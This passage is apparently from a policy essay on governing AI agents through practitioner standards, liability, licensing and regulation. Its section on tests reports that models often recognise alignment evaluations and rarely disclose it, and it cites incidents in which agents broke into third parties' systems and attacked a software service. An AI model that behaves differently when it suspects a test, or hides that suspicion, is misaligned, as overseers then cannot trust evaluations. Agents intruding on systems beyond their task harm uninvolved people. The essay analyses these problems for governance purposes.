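A more promising answer is to write rules about things that change slowly. A rule that only the manager may add a contractor to the approved list depends on the firm and its bank, so a new model doesn't affect it. Where technical detail is unavoidable, a body could approve a general principle by consensus and let a small group update an annex every few months. That would give the group considerable power, and the boiler code case shows how two officers can misuse the power to interpret a standard, so the full committee would need to review each update, even if only after publication.

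### When a model suspects a test

A rule that an agent must pass a safety test before a firm uses it relies on the agent behaving in use as it did in the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. In 96 percent of cases in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

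Earlier models often recognised tests too. In AISI testing cited by IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so a tester who relied on Opus to mention its suspicions would have missed most of them. The 80 percent figure for Opus and the 96 percent figure for Mythos may measure different things, so they don't establish a trend.

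Evidence that a model suspects it is being tested does not prove that it behaves differently as a result. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and still be dangerous in ordinary use, unless it suspects a test there all the time too. To judge whether Mythos poses this risk, testers would also need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work, and how its behaviour changes when it does not.

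At the 96 percent rate, testers making that comparison need about 2,500 runs to collect 100 in which the model doesn't suspect a test. Those 100 may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because their tasks were too dull to resemble a test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models improve, since more capable models are likely to be better at concealing their awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

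Test results are still useful, but a firm learns much less from a pass than from a failure. If a model misbehaves even when it has identified a likely test, the firm has good reason not to deploy it. A certificate based on passing, however, could give customers more confidence than the evidence supports.

Monitoring agents after deployment helps only partly. Firms commonly use a second AI system to review an agent's actions and reasoning text, but these monitors depend on the properties that AISI found to be weakening. A norm requiring such a monitor could still be worthwhile, provided nobody treated the absence of an alert as proof that the agent had done nothing wrong.

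Outsiders can check external controls more reliably. An auditor can try to pay an unapproved contractor through the agent's account and see whether the bank refuses. The result does not depend on whether the agent suspects a test. For routine work, the auditor can also sample the logs, much as lawyers sample documents set aside as irrelevant.

Even good logs are harder to use when agents work in complicated arrangements. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others. He says that no human could then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. A norm could require each agent to record who instructed it, but an auditor would probably need another AI system to read the records.

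### Reasons to comply

Arizona State University's database covers 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings reports that about 30 percent of them, or roughly 190, publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The number with real enforcement may be lower, because the mechanisms listed in *Soft law 2.0*, another article on the database, include staff training and budgets as well as third-party checks. But some programmes may have had mechanisms that they did not publicise.

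The database is only a rough guide to practitioner bodies. About 79 percent of its programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, while 83 programmes were standards, professional guidelines or codes of conduct. All the programmes in the database predate the current generation of agents. Still, a body that published guidance on agents without planning how to get firms to follow it would repeat a common mistake.

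Firms sometimes comply without any threat of a penalty. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created their own rating system to avoid government interference. Firms may also comply to protect their reputation or to get something they need, such as a grant or insurance cover.

Insurers could be powerful allies of practitioner bodies, for instance by refusing to cover agents that lack proper logs. But they are still unsure how to treat the risk. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, explains that unpredictable failures make it hard to say what a company should have foreseen and what caused the harm. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) is more optimistic and identifies cover for AI agents as a growth market. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance depends on liability,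 since a company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

Buyers could apply similar pressure through contracts. A hotel chain might refuse to buy a purchasing agent unless the supplier met a named standard on approval screens. This would work best for large buyers, since a small hotel has to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. Nobody seems to have counted how many buyers have made such demands.

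Liability gives companies a more general reason to take care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to find and fix risks before release. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but experts say American law may not cover rogue agents. That uncertainty weakens the incentive, because a company's lawyers will press harder for a costly precaution if they expect to lose in court without it.

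Companies are most likely to break voluntary promises when keeping them would be expensive. Anthropic had committed to slow or stop its work if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, but it abandoned this commitment in the third version of its safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility and lists safety measures that cost the company business, including strong safeguards against biological misuse. His list is a fair answer to the claim that companies never make voluntary sacrifices. But stopping work while competitors continue is a larger sacrifice, and an industry norm would reduce it only if competitors followed the norm too.

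Most rules about logins and logs are cheap to follow and help a firm find its own mistakes, so firms will often follow them voluntarily. A norm requiring a developer to hold back a valuable model would probably need the force of law.

### People outside the field

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Sedona expected to face the same problems in case after case, so they had a reason to attend and enough experience to object. People harmed by agents often have neither. In AISI's August incident, Claude broke into systems belonging to third parties who had no part in the test. No committee could have invited them beforehand, because nobody knew who they would be.

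Consumer groups, lawyers for injured people, and insurers, who have an interest in preventing claims, could speak for them. Independent scientists could too. Cotra expects them to favour a different balance between safety and speed from company employees, since they could suffer from a loss of control over AI but would gain much less from faster progress. None is a perfect substitute. Insurers care most about losses they have to pay for, and consumer groups often cannot spare the time for committee work, as the European work on AI standards has shown.

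Defenders of practitioner bodies can reply that an injured person can still go to court, where a judge may give little weight to a standard from an unbalanced committee, but this helps only people who know what happened to them. Farrar recounts that in 2024 New York City launched a chatbot, MyCity, that told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. A waiter who lost money because an employer believed the chatbot might never have learned why.

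The reply is therefore weak for people who suffer small or hidden losses. A body could do better by funding worker and consumer representatives and giving them votes, but few existing committees do both.

### Licensing AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would write technical and ethical standards for each field and police one another. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could face malpractice claims or lose their livelihood.

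One of Sharma's examples is the rush to build medical AI in 2020. Developers produced hundreds of tools for COVID-19 within months, and built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients. An engineer who could lose a licence for releasing such a tool might have refused, even if an employer insisted.

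The threat of losing a licence would make premise 5 much less important. Sharma's plan relies on the premises about existing practice, knowledge and speed at least as heavily as Sedona's approach does, because the profession would need standards before it could discipline anyone for breaking them. The plan also makes premise 6 more pressing. If courts deferred to engineers as they do to doctors, engineers could decide what they owed to the people their products harmed.

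The plan would cover engineers but not most of the people who supervise agents, so a manager who approved forty orders in two minutes would need no licence. AI systems also lead a growing share of the work at Anthropic, and it is unclear how to discipline an engineer for a flaw that arose in such work.

### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines the scheme, which includes strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would likewise make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes.

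Punitive damages address a problem that Weil described in Noema, which is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company's expected bill is only $5 million. Weil would charge for the missing $95 million in cases where an agent did modest harm but could easily have caused a disaster. If such near-misses had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, punitive damages of $9.5 billion each would cover the difference.

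The calculation depends on near-misses being much more common than disasters. If the chance of a near-miss were only 1 in 5,000, the award would have to be $475 billion, which the company could not pay either. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. The scheme is therefore more convincing for failures that usually begin with small accidents than for a sudden catastrophe.

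Weil and Arnold argue that liability suits a new field because nobody has to identify the best precautions in advance. Each company chooses its own and pays if they fail, so the approach largely does not depend on premises 1 to 3. Liability also gives companies a reason to take care, and gives injured people a claim even if they had no say in the rules. But a court still has to trace the harm to a particular company's agent. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, so a failure of premise 4 would weaken liability as well.

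Weil (2026) acknowledges in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that existing law has gaps too. For example, Ramakrishnan, one of the two Reporters on the ALI's AI liability project, lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of product liability. That limit matters because some of the 2026 incidents involved harm caused by agents that their developers were still testing internally. Geistfeld (2026), the project's other Reporter, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring people against injury by more than the extra safety was worth to them.

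Under strict liability, a court would not need a practitioner standard to decide whether a company had been careful. Insurers would probably still want one to set premiums. Weil and Arnold accept that if negligence remained the rule, standards would matter in court as evidence. But they oppose making compliance a complete defence, because a company that had met the listed requirements would have less reason to take further precautions.

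### Direct regulation

A government could also write the rules itself and punish companies that broke them. Premise 5 would matter less because compliance would be compulsory. Inspectors with legal powers could examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, which would ease the problem with premise 2. People harmed by agents could at least influence the rules by voting, although details such as logging requirements rarely decide elections.

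Regulators would still need to know what to require. Weil and Arnold note that detailed rules require officials to identify specific precautions early, while best practice is still developing. Late technical standards have already delayed the EU's high-risk rules. Regulation therefore reduces the need for voluntary compliance much more than it reduces the need for technical knowledge or reliable checks.

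Regulation and practitioner standards can work together. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards for keeping AI under human control, enforced uniformly across companies and countries. Practitioners could write much of the technical detail, and a government could decide how much risk to accept. A regulator could instead hire enough engineers to write its own standards, but it would have to compete with AI companies for them.

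Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues suggest one way to divide the work, based on medieval English law about dogs. As Farrar explains, they would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. A chatbot with a clear owner would be like a Pomeranian, while a system that helps prioritise emergency patients would be like a pit bull and need closer regulation. A dangerous system that nobody controlled would be a wolf. Practitioner norms could help a good deal with the first kind of system and somewhat with the second, but not with the third, because it has no owner to follow them.

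### Where practitioners are most useful

Practitioner bodies are best suited to writing rules on agent identity, logging and interruption, because engineers have relevant experience and an auditor can check compliance without trusting the agent. A committee could also set a time limit for stopping an agent, which the government texts lack. For example, it could require any agent that makes payments to stop within five seconds of being ordered to, and require the firm to test this every month.

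Approval rules and spending limits would benefit from smaller groups that know a particular line of work. Hotel managers, chemical suppliers and insurers could probably agree that an agent must present each hazardous order separately, with the warning from the product page beside it. They would know how many such orders a person can review properly. But property managers should not set payment limits alone if tenants would bear part of the loss.

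Incident reporting needs both practitioners and legislators. Practitioners can design a form that separates near-misses from serious incidents and asks for the facts other firms need. But a firm that reports an accident risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to others. AISI and Anthropic published their incidents, but O'Keefe and Winter write that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and that independent researchers discovered this months later. A law could make reporting compulsory and give people harmed by an agent a right to be told.

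Practitioner bodies are least suited to deciding who pays for losses and whether an advanced model is safe enough to release. The firms most likely to attend the meetings also have the most to gain from shifting losses onto others. A few developers hold much of the evidence about model safety, and the available tests may not reveal how a model will behave in use. If a committee certified a model anyway, the developer could present the certificate in court as evidence of reasonable care, even if the model had identified nearly every run as a likely test.
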